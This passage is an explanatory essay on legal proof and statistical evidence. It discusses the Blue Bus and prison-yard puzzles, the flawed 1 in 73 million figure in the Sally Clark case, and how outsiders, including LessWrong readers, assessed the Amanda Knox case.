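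Wells thought that jurors ask whether a verdict would force them to disbelieve the evidence. Someone who decides that a grey bus killed the dog must think that the attendant made a mistake, but can still accept that Blue Bus runs 80% of the traffic. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, repeated the experiment and, by Tripp's account, refuted this explanation. They also found that participants trusted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so a preference for people did not explain the difference. Their tests best supported the idea that jurors resist finding a defendant liable when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent. But what participants said they could imagine accounted for only part of their verdicts.

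### Missing evidence

The legal scholar David Kaye argued in 1979 that a claimant who offers only a statistic should lose because her evidence is suspiciously thin. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people hit by a Blue Bus would find further evidence against the company, such as paint on a coat or an entry in a driver's log, while only 10% of people hit by another company's bus would find such evidence against Blue Bus. Then 10% of the first group and 90% of the second would have nothing but the 80% figure to bring to court. Having only that figure is nine times as probable for a claimant hit by another company's bus, so the odds that a Blue Bus hit her fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

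Dale Nance reaches a similar result by treating completeness of the evidence as a separate requirement. He thinks a court should not find against a defendant, however probable the claim, if evidence that one would reasonably expect to see is missing. Tribe adds the practical concern that if a market share were enough, claimants would have no incentive to look for more evidence, and a company with four-fifths of the buses would pay for "five-fifths" of the unexplained accidents, however carefully its drivers drove. He would accept the statistic alone if the claimant had a good explanation for having nothing else, which may be why *Sindell* seems fairer than Blue Bus.

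This account deals well with Blue Bus but not with the prisoners or the gatecrashers. In those cases, by stipulation, no further evidence exists and nobody is to blame for its absence. Most people still want to acquit. They may not fully accept the stipulation, since it is hard to imagine a murder in a prison yard that left no blood on anyone's clothes and no prisoner willing to talk. But if a reader does accept it and still wants to acquit, missing evidence cannot be the reason.

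### Evidence that would be the same whatever he did

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that the problem with the evidence against the prisoner is that it does not depend on what he did. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false. The belief that the prisoner attacked the guard is not sensitive, because the same statistic would apply to him if he had been the one man who stood aside. By contrast, a witness who had watched him stand aside would probably not have accused him.

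If courts had to reach only sensitive verdicts, a mistaken verdict could never be justified. In *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, Ross gives the example of many convincing witnesses who give the same testimony and, improbably, are all wrong. The court would be justified in believing them, but its verdict would not be sensitive, because the court reached it even though it was false.

Enoch and his colleagues think courts should care about sensitivity mainly because of incentives. A prisoner deciding whether to join the attack gains nothing by holding back if the court will convict him simply for having been in the yard. He also gains nothing if the court will acquit everyone, since the attackers then go free too. Under either rule, his reason to hold back is the chance that a camera or a witness will show who did what. The incentive argument therefore shows only that convicting on the statistic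 would add punishment without adding deterrence. That is a good reason to acquit if courts punish to deter, but not if they punish because killers deserve it.

In a related argument, some legal scholars conclude that the statistic has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so no value as evidence, because the prosecution could present it against any prisoner in the yard, guilty or innocent. Whether they are right depends on what you knew beforehand. If you already knew that 99 of the 100 prisoners had attacked, then 99% is your prior probability, and picking out one prisoner at random adds nothing. But suppose you knew only that some of them might have attacked, and thought every number of attackers from 0 to 100 equally likely. Each prisoner would then have had a 50% chance of being an attacker. Learning that 99 attacked raises this to 99%, so the likelihood ratio is 99.

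Christian Dahlman has also argued that the ratio is well above 1 on plausible assumptions, while Marcello Di Bello thinks it is unknown because it varies with the background information. If Dahlman is right, naked statistics can be strong evidence and still fail to persuade.

### Knowledge, alternatives and explanations

You can be almost certain that your lottery ticket has lost, but you don't know it until you see the winning numbers. Several philosophers think that a verdict requires knowledge, and that a court convicting the prisoner would lack it in the same way. Clayton Littlejohn argues that the evidence must make it sufficiently probable that the court knows the defendant is guilty. Sarah Moss argues that a degree of confidence can itself be knowledge. On her account, a civil claim succeeds if the court is at least 50% confident in it and this confidence amounts to knowledge, while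 a criminal conviction requires the court to know that the defendant is extremely likely to be guilty, or simply that he is guilty.

These accounts allow for reasonable mistakes, because a court can know that a man is very probably guilty even if he turns out to be innocent. But the accounts still have to explain why a statistic can't provide knowledge. Judith Jarvis Thomson answered in 1986 that a statistic has no causal connection with the fact in dispute. The accident would have caused a witness's memory of a blue bus, but it did not cause the Blue Bus Company's market share.

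Moss answers that knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives. Georgi Gardiner applies the same idea to standards of proof without requiring knowledge. On her view, the evidence must rule out every possible error that the court cannot properly ignore, and a stricter standard lets the court ignore fewer of them. In the yard, the obvious possibility is that the accused is the man who stood aside, and the prosecution has no evidence that he isn't. Gardiner's account resembles the way defence lawyers argue, but it needs a test for which possibilities a court may ignore. If a court ignores the possibility that five independent witnesses are all lying, it presumably does so because that is so improbable. If low probability is enough there, Gardiner has to explain why a 1% chance is too high to ignore in the yard.

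Martin Smith's account uses "normic support" instead of probability. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says she saw the accused strike the guard but he didn't, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a grudge. But if the only evidence is that all but one of the prisoners joined the attack, no such explanation is needed for him to be the one who stood aside.

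Smith's account fits the experiments better than its competitors. It could explain why participants were reluctant to rely on the tyre tracks, even though the tracks were causally connected to the accident. Two of the grey buses had matching tyres, and the presence of one of them on the road that day needs no special explanation, whereas a mistake in the attendant's log does seem to need one.

An account can describe people's reactions correctly without justifying them. Suppose a court convicts 100 defendants on the word of witnesses who are right 95% of the time, and could convict another 100 on statistics that make each of them 99% likely to be guilty. It should expect five innocent people in the first group and one in the second. Smith's rule allows only the convictions based on witnesses, even though they punish more innocent people. Knowledge-based accounts have the same problem, and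 Enoch and his colleagues deny that knowledge should matter to legal liability at all.

### Is the reluctance a bias?

Larry Laudan and David Papineau have concluded that the preference for witnesses over statistics is an unwarranted bias. Psychologists have found that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and that their memories can be manipulated. Fingerprint examiners can also change their judgement when they know more about the case. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that the 4% risk of error in Nesson's original yard may only be more obvious than the risk with an eyewitness, which nobody can calculate as precisely. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil judgment.

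Few scholars go that far. Ross finds it implausible that bare statistics are always acceptable, because a court could then rely on figures about race or sex. Innocent members of a group with a high crime rate would face a greater risk of conviction than other innocent people. Real statistics are also less certain than the ones in the examples. Everyone agrees that exactly 99 prisoners attacked in the yard, but in a real case someone has to choose which group to put the defendant in. A spectator at the rodeo can belong both to that day's crowd and to the class of people who have never trespassed. Witnesses raise a similar problem, though, since a nervous witness who gives a detailed description belongs to two groups that may differ in accuracy.

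These are good reasons for courts to be wary of statistics in practice, but they do not show that the prisoner should go free. A court that regularly convicts on evidence with a 5% risk of error can't acquit him merely because there is a 1% risk that he is innocent. It would need a reason other than accuracy, such as fairness between groups or public respect for verdicts, and neither is as obviously at stake here as in a case about race.

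### DNA matches from a database

Police sometimes suspect someone only because a search of a DNA database produced a match. Ross imagines a sexual assault in a secluded park. The victim cannot describe the attacker, but DNA from the crime matches a man whose profile is on file for an unrelated reason. A forensic scientist puts the chance that the DNA is not his at one in ten million.

Forensic scientists usually estimate something slightly different, the chance that an unrelated person's DNA would match. Suppose that five million men could have committed the assault and that, before the test, each was equally likely to have done it. If the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in ten million, the expected number of such matches among the innocent men is 0.5, in addition to the true match. The man in the database is then only about 67% likely to be the source. With a much rarer profile, the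 chance of a coincidence becomes negligible, and the remaining doubts are about laboratory errors, close relatives and innocent ways the DNA could have got there.

In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), a state appeal court considered a match for which the chance of another source was one in a quintillion (a one followed by eighteen zeros). It held that such a match could support a guilty verdict if the place, amount and type of material ruled out casual contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal probabilism reports that other American appeal courts have accepted database matches without further evidence, though Ross finds no general legal consensus.

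These rulings are awkward for Smith, who treats database matches like the case against the prisoner. A coincidental match, however rare, needs no more explanation than a lottery win, so his rule seems to require an acquittal even when the odds of such a match are one in a quintillion. Enoch and his colleagues can treat the two cases differently. If the man had not left his DNA in the park, the laboratory would almost certainly not have matched him, so he would have escaped conviction by staying away. Di Bello also separates the cases, by weighing the harm done by mistakes together with fairness to defendants. He concludes that a 1 in 100 chance of error is too high, but that DNA evidence can be acceptable.

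### How much confidence belief requires

Courts must treat a defendant as guilty or not guilty, but an onlooker can just say that the prisoner is 99% likely to have done it. Does she also *believe* that he did it? The answer matters in law if, as in *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a tribunal must actually believe the claim.

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that ordinary belief requires very little confidence. In their example, horse A has a 45% chance of winning a race, B has 28% and C has 27%. It sounds fine to say "I think A will win" or "I believe A will win", although A will probably lose. Saying flatly "A will win" would be going too far. They conclude that you need less evidence to believe something than to assert it, and that believing it may require only thinking it more likely than the alternatives.

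Their other arguments also rely on what sounds right in English. "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds odd, but "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" is fine. If you hold one of a hundred lottery tickets, you seem entitled to believe that it will lose, but not to state flatly that it will. They add that "Tim thinks it's raining, but he doesn't believe that it is" sounds like a contradiction, which suggests that believing something requires no more than thinking it.

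They also point out that "I don't think she's coming" usually means "I think she's not coming". The negation shifts in the same way with other weak verbs, such as "want" and "advise", but not with strong ones, such as "need" and "command", or with "is certain". If I am not certain that she's coming, it doesn't follow that I am certain she isn't.

Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, disputes most of this. He argues that people who say "I believe it's raining" are often softening a claim about the weather rather than reporting a state of mind, so the sentence is poor evidence of what belief is. People have conflicting intuitions about the lottery because losing is nearly, but not completely, certain. Negated verbs behave differently across languages for no clear reason. The English "hope" shifts its negation as "think" does, but the German *hoffen* does not. Rothschild himself has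 since conceded that the argument from negation does not work and is at most suggestive.

Clarke's main objection is that English has other ways to describe belief. He found candidates in translations of a verse in Paul's letter to the Romans, which use "hold", "maintain", "conclude" and "reckon" for the same Greek verb, and then looked for modern, non-religious uses. It makes sense to say that a driver thinks a right turn is legal but is not satisfied that it is, or that he has concluded that he may turn but is not certain. "Has concluded" and "is satisfied" are therefore ordinary expressions for a state stronger than thinking something likely but weaker than certainty. Clarke thinks the horse race is a special case, because nobody expects more than a guess about who will win.

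Clarke's examples show that ordinary speakers have a strong kind of belief as well as a weak one. The horse race is good evidence that the word "believe" sometimes expresses something very weak. His examples do not show that the word always expresses the strong kind, and he does not claim that it does.

### What "I believe he did it" commits a speaker to

In its weak sense, "I believe he did it" means only that the speaker thinks he is more likely to have done it than anyone else she has in mind. If three suspects have probabilities of 45%, 28% and 27%, she can say this about the first, although he is more likely to be innocent than guilty and even a civil claim against him should fail. She is not claiming to be sure, to know it, or to have evidence that would satisfy a court. "He did it" is a stronger claim, and anyone who hears it can fairly ask how she knows.

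Listeners may still hear more than she meant. Clarke notes that adding "I believe" can make a statement more emphatic in some settings and more tentative in others. Listeners usually have to judge from context or ask her how sure she is.

The negative form is more misleading. "I don't believe he did it" normally means that the speaker thinks he is innocent. A juror who thinks there is an 80% chance that he is guilty, but votes to acquit, would mislead people by saying this, just as people mislead when they treat "not proved" as "disproved". "I'm not satisfied that he did it" would be accurate, because it doesn't imply that she is satisfied that he is innocent.

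The Massachusetts court can hardly have meant belief in the weak sense. A juror who knows only that Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses can believe, in that sense, that a Blue Bus caused the accident, so the claim would pass a test of "actual belief". If three companies owned 45%, 28% and 27% of the buses, a claimant could even win with a probability below 50%. The test can exclude naked statistics only if "belief" means something closer to being satisfied.

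A vote also differs from a belief of either kind. Cohen, who devised the gatecrasher example, distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means adopting it as a premise for deciding what to do in a particular context. Acceptance, unlike belief, is a choice. A juror at the prisoner's trial may believe that he killed the guard, and would be wise to bet on it, but she can still refuse to accept it as a reason for sending him to prison.

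## Sally Clark: a number that persuaded a jury

In November 1999 a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. An expert witness had told the jurors that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome, is the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. Her second succeeded in 2003, after she had spent more than three years in prison.

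Clark's first child, Christopher, died in December 1996 aged 11 weeks, while her husband was at an office party. The pathologist, Alan Williams, found signs of a lung infection and gave that as the cause. Her second, Harry, died in January 1998 aged 8 weeks, while her husband was in another room preparing a bottle. Williams concluded that someone had shaken the baby. He then re-examined slides of Christopher's lungs, found what he took to be signs of smothering, and decided that the first death had been unnatural too.

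Nobody had noticed an injury on either boy while he was alive, and both seemed well cared for. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) pointed out that the verdict therefore had to depend on the medical evidence. The doctors disagreed, and two of the prosecution's own experts would have recorded the cause of each death as "unascertained". The jury convicted by ten votes to two.

### Where 1 in 73 million came from

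The figure came from Sir Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician who was writing the preface to a large study of sudden infant deaths. The study covered about 470,000 births in five regions of England between 1993 and 1996, and 363 of the babies died cot deaths, or about 1 in 1,300. The risk was higher if anyone in the household smoked, if nobody earned a wage, or if the mother was under 27 and already had a child. None of these applied to the Clarks. For such families the study gave a rate of 0.117 cot deaths per 1,000 births, or 1 in 8,543. Meadow told the jury to multiply this by itself:

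*1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000*

He said that, with about 700,000 births a year in Britain, two cot deaths in one family would happen by chance about once a century. He compared this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National and winning four years in a row.

The once-a-century claim was wrong even if the multiplication was right, because it applied the rate for the safest families to every birth in the country. At the overall rate, the same multiplication gives 1 in 1.7 million, or a case every two or three years. Joyce (2002) reported in *Beyond reasonable doubt* that a British cot-death charity heard of one or two cases a year.

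The 1 in 8,543 figure was also much less certain than it seemed. The statistician Philip Dawid examined it for Clark's defence before her first appeal. The study did not fully explain the calculation, but in *Sally Clark Appeal* Dawid guessed that it might rest on as few as four cot deaths in families without the risk factors. If so, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high, and squaring it would give about 1 in 9 million.

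### Why the deaths may not be independent

Multiplying the two chances is correct only if one cot death leaves the risk to the next child unchanged. Grand National results in different years are largely unrelated, but brothers share genes and a home. If some unknown hazard in their genes or home contributed to the first death, it probably threatened the second child too. The first death should therefore raise one's estimate of the risk to the second child.

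Meadow's figure had already appeared in the study's report, which warned that the multiplication ignored any other causes that might run in families. The jurors saw the table of rates without the warning, but one of the study's editors, Professor Berry, told them that squaring the rate was an oversimplification. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) later said that the method was, in general, "statistically invalid".

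The philosopher Neven Sesardic thinks the statisticians were too confident. In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007), he argues that whether cot deaths are independent is a question for medical research, and that bereaved parents may take extra care that lowers the risk. He cites several specialists who found no increased risk to later siblings, while other studies put the increase at between two and six times.

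More recent data suggest that one sudden infant death in a family raises the risk of another. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Examining recurrent SUDI in families* gives a rate of 3.93 sudden unexpected deaths per 1,000 births among British families who had already lost a baby this way. That is about four times the rate for all families in the study Meadow used. Some of the difference probably comes from smoking and other known risks, which the Clarks did not have. Treating the two deaths as independent was a poor assumption, but nobody knows how much a first death raises the risk for a family like theirs.

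### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even an accurate figure would have measured only how likely a family was, in advance, to suffer two cot deaths. The jury needed to know how likely it was that Clark's babies had died naturally, given that both were dead. Confusing these probabilities is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to treat the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent as the probability that the accused is innocent.

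Dawid showed that this reasoning would also prove that Clark's sons had not been murdered, because very few families lose two babies to murder. It would even prove that the boys were still alive, because very few families lose two babies to any cause.

*People v. Collins*, the Los Angeles robbery case, had involved both this fallacy and the same false assumption of independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the prosecutor's 1 in 12 million was at best the chance that a random innocent couple would match the description, but the jurors presumably took it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. Somebody had certainly committed the robbery, so the Collins jury needed to ask how many other couples might match. Clark's jury needed to compare possible causes of death instead, because it was unclear whether there had been any crime.

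### Comparing two rare explanations

Two murders and two cot deaths would each leave two dead babies, so the deaths alone have a likelihood ratio of 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two explanations then depend on how common each was to begin with. Dawid found that 14 of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996 were later classed as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate, as Meadow had squared the cot death rate, gives about 1 in 2 billion for two murders.

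On these figures, among 2 billion families like the Clarks, about 27 would lose two babies to cot death and one would lose two to murder. If those are the only possible causes, the probability of murder is 1 in 28, or about 3.5%, the figure Dawid (2008) gives in *Statistics and the Law*. He called his murder calculation "at least as spurious" as Meadow's and offered it only to show what the court should have compared.

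Ray Hill, a mathematician who campaigned for Clark's release, tried to replace the squaring with better estimates. According to Joyce, he first estimated that one cot death in a family made another 10 to 22 times more likely. He later lowered this to between 5 and 10 times, according to the Folbigg Inquiry, an Australian inquiry into another mother's convictions. If a second cot death is 10 times more likely and nothing else in Dawid's calculation changes, the probability of murder falls to about 0.4%.

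That is too generous to the defence, because murders in one family are not independent either. A parent who has killed one baby without being caught will usually be looking after the next. Hill put the chance that an infant is murdered at 1 in 21,700, and the chance of a second killing after a first at about 1 in 128. Combining these with the overall rate of cot death gives a probability of murder between 6% and 11%.

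Sesardic used much higher figures for murder. He thought that about 10% of recorded cot deaths might be hidden murders. Cot deaths are so much more common than known murders that reclassifying that tenth would more than double the number of murders. He also put the chance of a second killing at 1 in 10. The table shows what the different assumptions imply without any other evidence.

| Assumptions | Two cot deaths | Two murders | Probability of murder |
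|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid: both rates squared | 1 in 73 million | 1 in 2 billion | 3.5% |
| Hill: second cot death 10 times likelier | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | 6% |
| Hill: second cot death 5 times likelier | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | 11% |
| Hill's murder figures, with independent cot deaths | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 2.8 million | 38% |
| Sesardic: second cot death 4 times likelier | 1 in 520,000 | 1 in 81,000 | 87% |
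| Sesardic: independent cot deaths | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 81,000 | 96% |

The chance of a second killing makes the most difference, and nobody can measure it, since it concerns parents whose first killing went undetected. Sesardic took his figure of 1 in 10 from Joyce, who had deliberately set it too high to show that Clark would probably be innocent even then. If Joyce was right that the figure is too high, Sesardic's results overstate the chance of guilt. But Sesardic was right that the statisticians' figures for murder were too low, at least in Dawid's case, since the police recorded about 30 infant killings a year. Even in the last row, the chance of innocence is about 4%, far above 1 in 73 million.

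### The medical evidence

These calculations all leave out the medical evidence. They also leave out the possibility that one boy died naturally and the other did not, or that an identifiable illness killed one of them. Christopher's death was originally attributed to an infection.

Dawid explained how to add the medical evidence. If the signs on the bodies had, for example, a 1 in 20 chance of appearing after murder and a 1 in 100 chance after cot death, their likelihood ratio would be 5. The criminal standard of proof is usually estimated at 90%. Reaching it would take a ratio of about 250 starting from Dawid's 3.5%, or about 75 from Hill's 11%.

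The prosecution's evidence might have produced a large ratio, and Joyce was wrong to reduce it to the fact that both children were dead. Sesardic lists a tear inside Christopher's upper lip, an unusual nosebleed, an apparently healed rib fracture in Harry, fresh bleeding around his spine and tiny haemorrhages on an eyelid. Clark had also given inconsistent accounts of where one of the babies was when he died.

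But much of this evidence depended on Williams. He had not cut into Christopher's supposed bruises to confirm them, and the photographs of the torn lip were too poor for anyone to check the injury. Before the trial, a prosecution expert accepted that bleeding Williams had reported inside Harry's eyes almost certainly came from an error in preparing the slides. If Williams was unreliable, several of the findings could be wrong together, so it would have been a mistake to multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

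### The two appeals

At the first appeal, in October 2000, the defence asked the judges to hear Dawid and another statistical expert, Ian Evett. Lord Justice Henry refused, saying that "it's hardly rocket science". The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million was "no help" in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but they thought the rest of the case was overwhelming. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected that the judges had settled for written submissions from the statisticians.

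Clark's supporters then discovered laboratory results that neither side's lawyers had seen. Tests on samples from Harry's body had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the fluid around his brain and spine, which is normally sterile. Williams had known about these results since early 1998. At the trial, the jurors had asked whether there were blood tests for Harry. Williams returned to the witness box and said that some blood had gone for toxicology and viral studies, but he did not mention the bacteria. The Court of Appeal accepted that he had acted in good faith but found his explanation for withholding the results "wholly unacceptable".

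At the second appeal, in January 2003, a pathologist called by the defence, Professor Morris, testified that infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. Dr Klein, an infectious-disease specialist called by the prosecution, said the data "did not fit with anything I have ever seen". The judges found the two men equally impressive but did not have to choose between them, because a conviction is unsafe if new evidence might reasonably have changed the jury's decision, and Morris's evidence might have. The case over Christopher's death was too weak to support a conviction on its own, so the judges quashed both convictions. They doubted that any jury could now be sure whether the boys had died naturally, and did not themselves find that they had.

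The appeal judges heard only brief argument about the statistic, but said that it should never have gone before the jury in that form and would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. Yet the judgment that freed Clark repeated the prosecutor's fallacy. The judges wrote that if one death was not a cot death, the chance that the other was one would be 1 in 8,543. That figure is the chance that a baby in such a family will die a cot death, not the chance that a baby who has already died was a cot death victim.

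### How much the number swayed the jury

There is no direct evidence of how the jurors reached their verdict. The judges in 2003 suspected that the figure, with its comparison to the Grand National, "may have had a major effect on their thinking". People who attended the trial said much the same, according to Joyce. While the experts argued over whether and how anyone had killed the babies, listeners could hold on to the number as something definite. The prosecutor also used it as a starting point, asking Meadow to agree that the deaths had suspicious features in addition to being so improbable.

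Sesardic notes, however, that medical evidence filled most of the trial and that Meadow mentioned the statistic only briefly. The judge warned the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics", but also said they might attach some significance to the figure. The question about Harry's blood shows that at least some jurors were following the medical evidence closely. Given how divided the doctors were, the number probably helped to convict Clark, but she might have been convicted without it.

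### What changed in Britain

Two similar prosecutions also failed in 2003. A jury acquitted Trupti Patel in June, and Angela Cannings won her appeal in December. The Court of Appeal explained its decision to free Cannings in *Cannings, R v* (2004). It held that prosecutors should not prosecute a parent for repeated unexplained infant deaths when reputable experts seriously disagree about whether the causes were natural, unless there is other strong evidence. An official review covered 298 convictions of parents and carers for killing children. By May 2004 it had completed 97 cases and recommended further action in five, according to Dawid.

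The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, struck Meadow off its register in 2005. He had told the Council that he was quoting the statistics and not pretending to be a statistician. A court overturned the decision in 2006, although the Council won part of a further appeal.

Statisticians also began to work more closely with the courts. The Royal Statistical Society set up a group on statistics and law, which has written four guides for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists, according to the Society's *Statistics and the Law*. In 2022 the group published a report on murder cases against health workers, in which it urged all parties to consult professional statisticians. The Society referred readers back to that report in 2024, during the dispute over the conviction of the nurse Lucy Letby.

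## Amanda Knox and Lucy Letby: outsiders who dispute a verdict

Statisticians and campaigners with no part in Sally Clark's trial helped to show what was wrong with the case against her. Outsiders have since challenged many other verdicts, and they are not always right. Amanda Knox, an American student, spent nearly four years in an Italian prison over a murder, and Italy's highest court finally acquitted her of it in 2015. Lucy Letby, an English nurse, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others, and an official body is reviewing her convictions. We can compare what outsiders said at the time about the Knox case with its final outcome, but we can't yet do that for Letby because the review is still under way.

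### The verdicts on Knox

On the night of November 1, 2007, someone sexually assaulted and killed Meredith Kercher, a British student, in the house she shared with Knox in Perugia. Police soon arrested Knox and her new boyfriend, Raffaele Sollecito. They also arrested Patrick Lumumba, the owner of the bar where Knox worked, whom she had accused under questioning. A print in Kercher's room then led police to Rudy Guede, a local man who had fled to Germany. Lumumba had an alibi, and police released him on November 20, the day German police arrested Guede. A court convicted Guede in a separate trial in 2008, but prosecutors still argued that Knox and Sollecito had taken part.

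| Date | Court | Decision on the murder charge against Knox and Sollecito |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Perugia trial court | Guilty |
| October 2011 | Perugia appeal court | Acquitted |
| March 2013 | Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court | Acquittal cancelled, new appeal ordered |
| January 2014 | Florence appeal court | Guilty |
| March 2015 | Court of Cassation | Acquitted, with no further appeal |

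The Court of Cassation published its reasons in September 2015. It severely criticised the investigation and found no reliable biological trace of Knox or Sollecito in the room where Kercher died. But it accepted that Knox had been in the house at the time, which she denies. The ruling therefore supports people who thought the murder case against her was far too weak, but it doesn't support everything her defenders said.

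Knox's separate conviction for slandering Lumumba still stands. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated her rights by questioning her without a lawyer and with an interpreter who did not stay neutral. Italian judges reopened the slander case, but a Florence court convicted her again in 2024, relying on a handwritten note she had produced after the questioning. The Court of Cassation upheld that decision in January 2025. She had already served the three-year sentence.

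### What LessWrong readers thought in 2009

Days after the first guilty verdict, a writer using the name komponisto ran a survey on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and its errors. *You Be the Jury* (2009) sent readers to two campaign websites, one arguing that the defendants were guilty and the other that they were innocent. Readers gave a probability of guilt for each of the three people convicted. Komponisto hid his own opinion and asked everyone to answer before reading other replies.

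An early tally put the average probability that Knox was guilty at 35%, with a median of 20%. After the 2011 acquittal, *Amanda Knox: post mortem* (2011) collected the estimates from this thread and a later one. Its table has 55 rows, with an average of 27% for Knox and a median of 20%. Only eight people thought her more likely guilty than not, and four put the probability at 90% or higher, which is roughly where judges place the criminal standard of proof.

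These people were volunteers on one website, and the table includes komponisto and others who had already read his arguments. Some chose figures near 50% to show that they did not know. Their average estimate of the probability that Guede was guilty was only 87%. A juror with that estimate who required 90% to convict would have acquitted the man whose DNA was inside the victim's body, so the readers may have been too cautious in general rather than especially perceptive about Knox.

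### "The Amanda Knox Test"

Komponisto then gave his own view in *The Amanda Knox Test* (2009), subtitled "How an Hour on the Internet Beats a Year in the Courtroom". He put the probability of Knox's guilt at about 1 in 1,000, and said an hour was more than a skilled reasoner should need.

He starts by noting that very few young women with no history of violence commit murder, and fewer still join two men in a sexual killing. He then reasons backwards from the body to a suspect, because the evidence closest to a crime is usually the most informative. Kercher's bedroom was full of Guede's traces. Once Guede's guilt explains Kercher's death, anyone who claims that Knox was also involved needs separate evidence for it.

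Komponisto thought the remaining evidence was close to worthless. The prosecution had a kitchen knife from Sollecito's flat with a minute amount of DNA on the blade, said to be Kercher's, and a clasp from Kercher's bra with DNA said to be Sollecito's. The rest was mostly behaviour, such as Knox's changing accounts and a three-second call to Kercher's phone. He argued that it would be far stranger for the caller to be a murderer than for someone to make an odd phone call, so the murder was a poor explanation for the call.

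The argument is easier to judge with numbers, which I have not taken from the post but invented for illustration.

Suppose that of 1,000 people whose housemate is murdered, 100 did it alone, 1 helped an outsider, and 899 had nothing to do with it. Before anyone identifies the killer, each of the 1,000 has about a 10% chance of being involved. If an outsider then turns out to be the killer, that rules out the 100 who acted alone, and the chance falls to 1 in 900. The table adds some of the other evidence, treating each item as independent.

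| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Knox took part |
|---|---|---|
| Her housemate was murdered | (starting point) | 10% |
| Guede was one of the killers | about 1/100 | 0.11% |
| Odd behaviour and changing accounts | 10 | 1.1% |
| No trace of her in the bedroom | 1/5 | 0.22% |
| Signs that someone staged a burglary | 100 | 18% |

The second row contains komponisto's best point, which holds up well. Identifying Guede makes Knox's involvement about a hundred times less likely, though his guilt doesn't rule out hers.

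He was wrong to say that the DNA evidence against Guede is so strong that it outweighs everything else. The DNA shows almost conclusively that Guede was there, but he would have left it whether or not Knox had helped him. The evidence in her favour is that nobody found comparable traces of her, and its strength depends on how often someone who joins in such an attack leaves none.

The last row shows how much depends on disputed facts. The prosecution argued that someone had broken a window from inside to fake a burglary, which a resident would have more reason to do than a stranger. If only a guilty Knox would have staged the burglary, staging starts out no more likely than her guilt, so establishing it takes very strong evidence. If Guede or someone else might also have staged it, staging is easier to believe but is weaker evidence of her guilt.

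### The commenters' objections

Several readers thought komponisto had started from the wrong prior probability. He had used the chance that someone like Knox would commit a murder in a given year, but a body had already been found in her house. One reader suggested starting at about 10%, the figure in the table. Komponisto was right that Guede's guilt lowers the probability again, but not necessarily to komponisto's starting figure, because someone with a key to the house is more likely than a random member of the public to have been an accomplice.

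His confidence drew even more criticism. One commenter on *The Amanda Knox Test* asked how anyone could be so sure using only second-hand information from the internet. Another said that he would certainly be wrong more than once if he judged 1,000 cases from two biased websites and a changing Wikipedia article. This objection succeeds, because you can't justify odds of 999 to 1 if there is even a 1 in 50 chance that your sources have misled you about something crucial. Komponisto conceded that he had not allowed enough for his own overconfidence, and raised his estimate to between 1% and 10%.

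Readers also accused komponisto of a double standard, since he accepted the DNA evidence against Guede but dismissed Sollecito's DNA on the bra clasp. The proper test is the likelihood ratio of each result. Police collected the clasp about six weeks after the murder, and Sollecito's supporters argued that it could have picked up his DNA through careless handling. Guede's DNA inside the victim's body is much harder to explain that way. This was a good reason to treat the two results differently, but komponisto hardly gave it when he wrote that the clasp "just plain does not count".

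Rolf Nelson made the most detailed attack in *Debunking komponisto on Amanda Knox* (2010). He accused komponisto of repeating claims from the Friends of Amanda campaign and leaving out much of the prosecution's case. Nelson's list included spots of Kercher's blood mixed with Knox's DNA, footprints revealed by luminol (a chemical that glows on contact with blood and some other substances), and a forensic finding that there had been several attackers. Others replied that housemates leave DNA all over a shared bathroom, and that the discussion had already dealt with most of these points. Nelson also took some of his own claims from a campaign site on the opposite side.

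If every item on Nelson's list had been sound and independent of the others, a high probability of guilt would have been reasonable. The two men disagreed more about which facts to trust than about how to reason, and an hour online was not enough to establish which facts were reliable.

Many readers found the pro-guilt website emotional and short of facts, and took this as a sign that the prosecution had no better evidence. One commenter called this a mistake, because campaigners publish weak material whether or not strong material exists. He was largely right, although campaigners who had strong evidence would presumably have published it too.

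### Reading guilt from behaviour

A police forensic scientist told the Perugia court that he became suspicious hours after the murder, when Knox swivelled her hips and said "hop la" while putting on shoe covers. Lumumba's lawyer, Carlo Pacelli, said in his closing argument that Knox had a "double soul", according to *Amanda Knox Part 3* (2017). If a gentle manner may hide a killer, any odd moment can be used as evidence against her while her gentleness is discounted.

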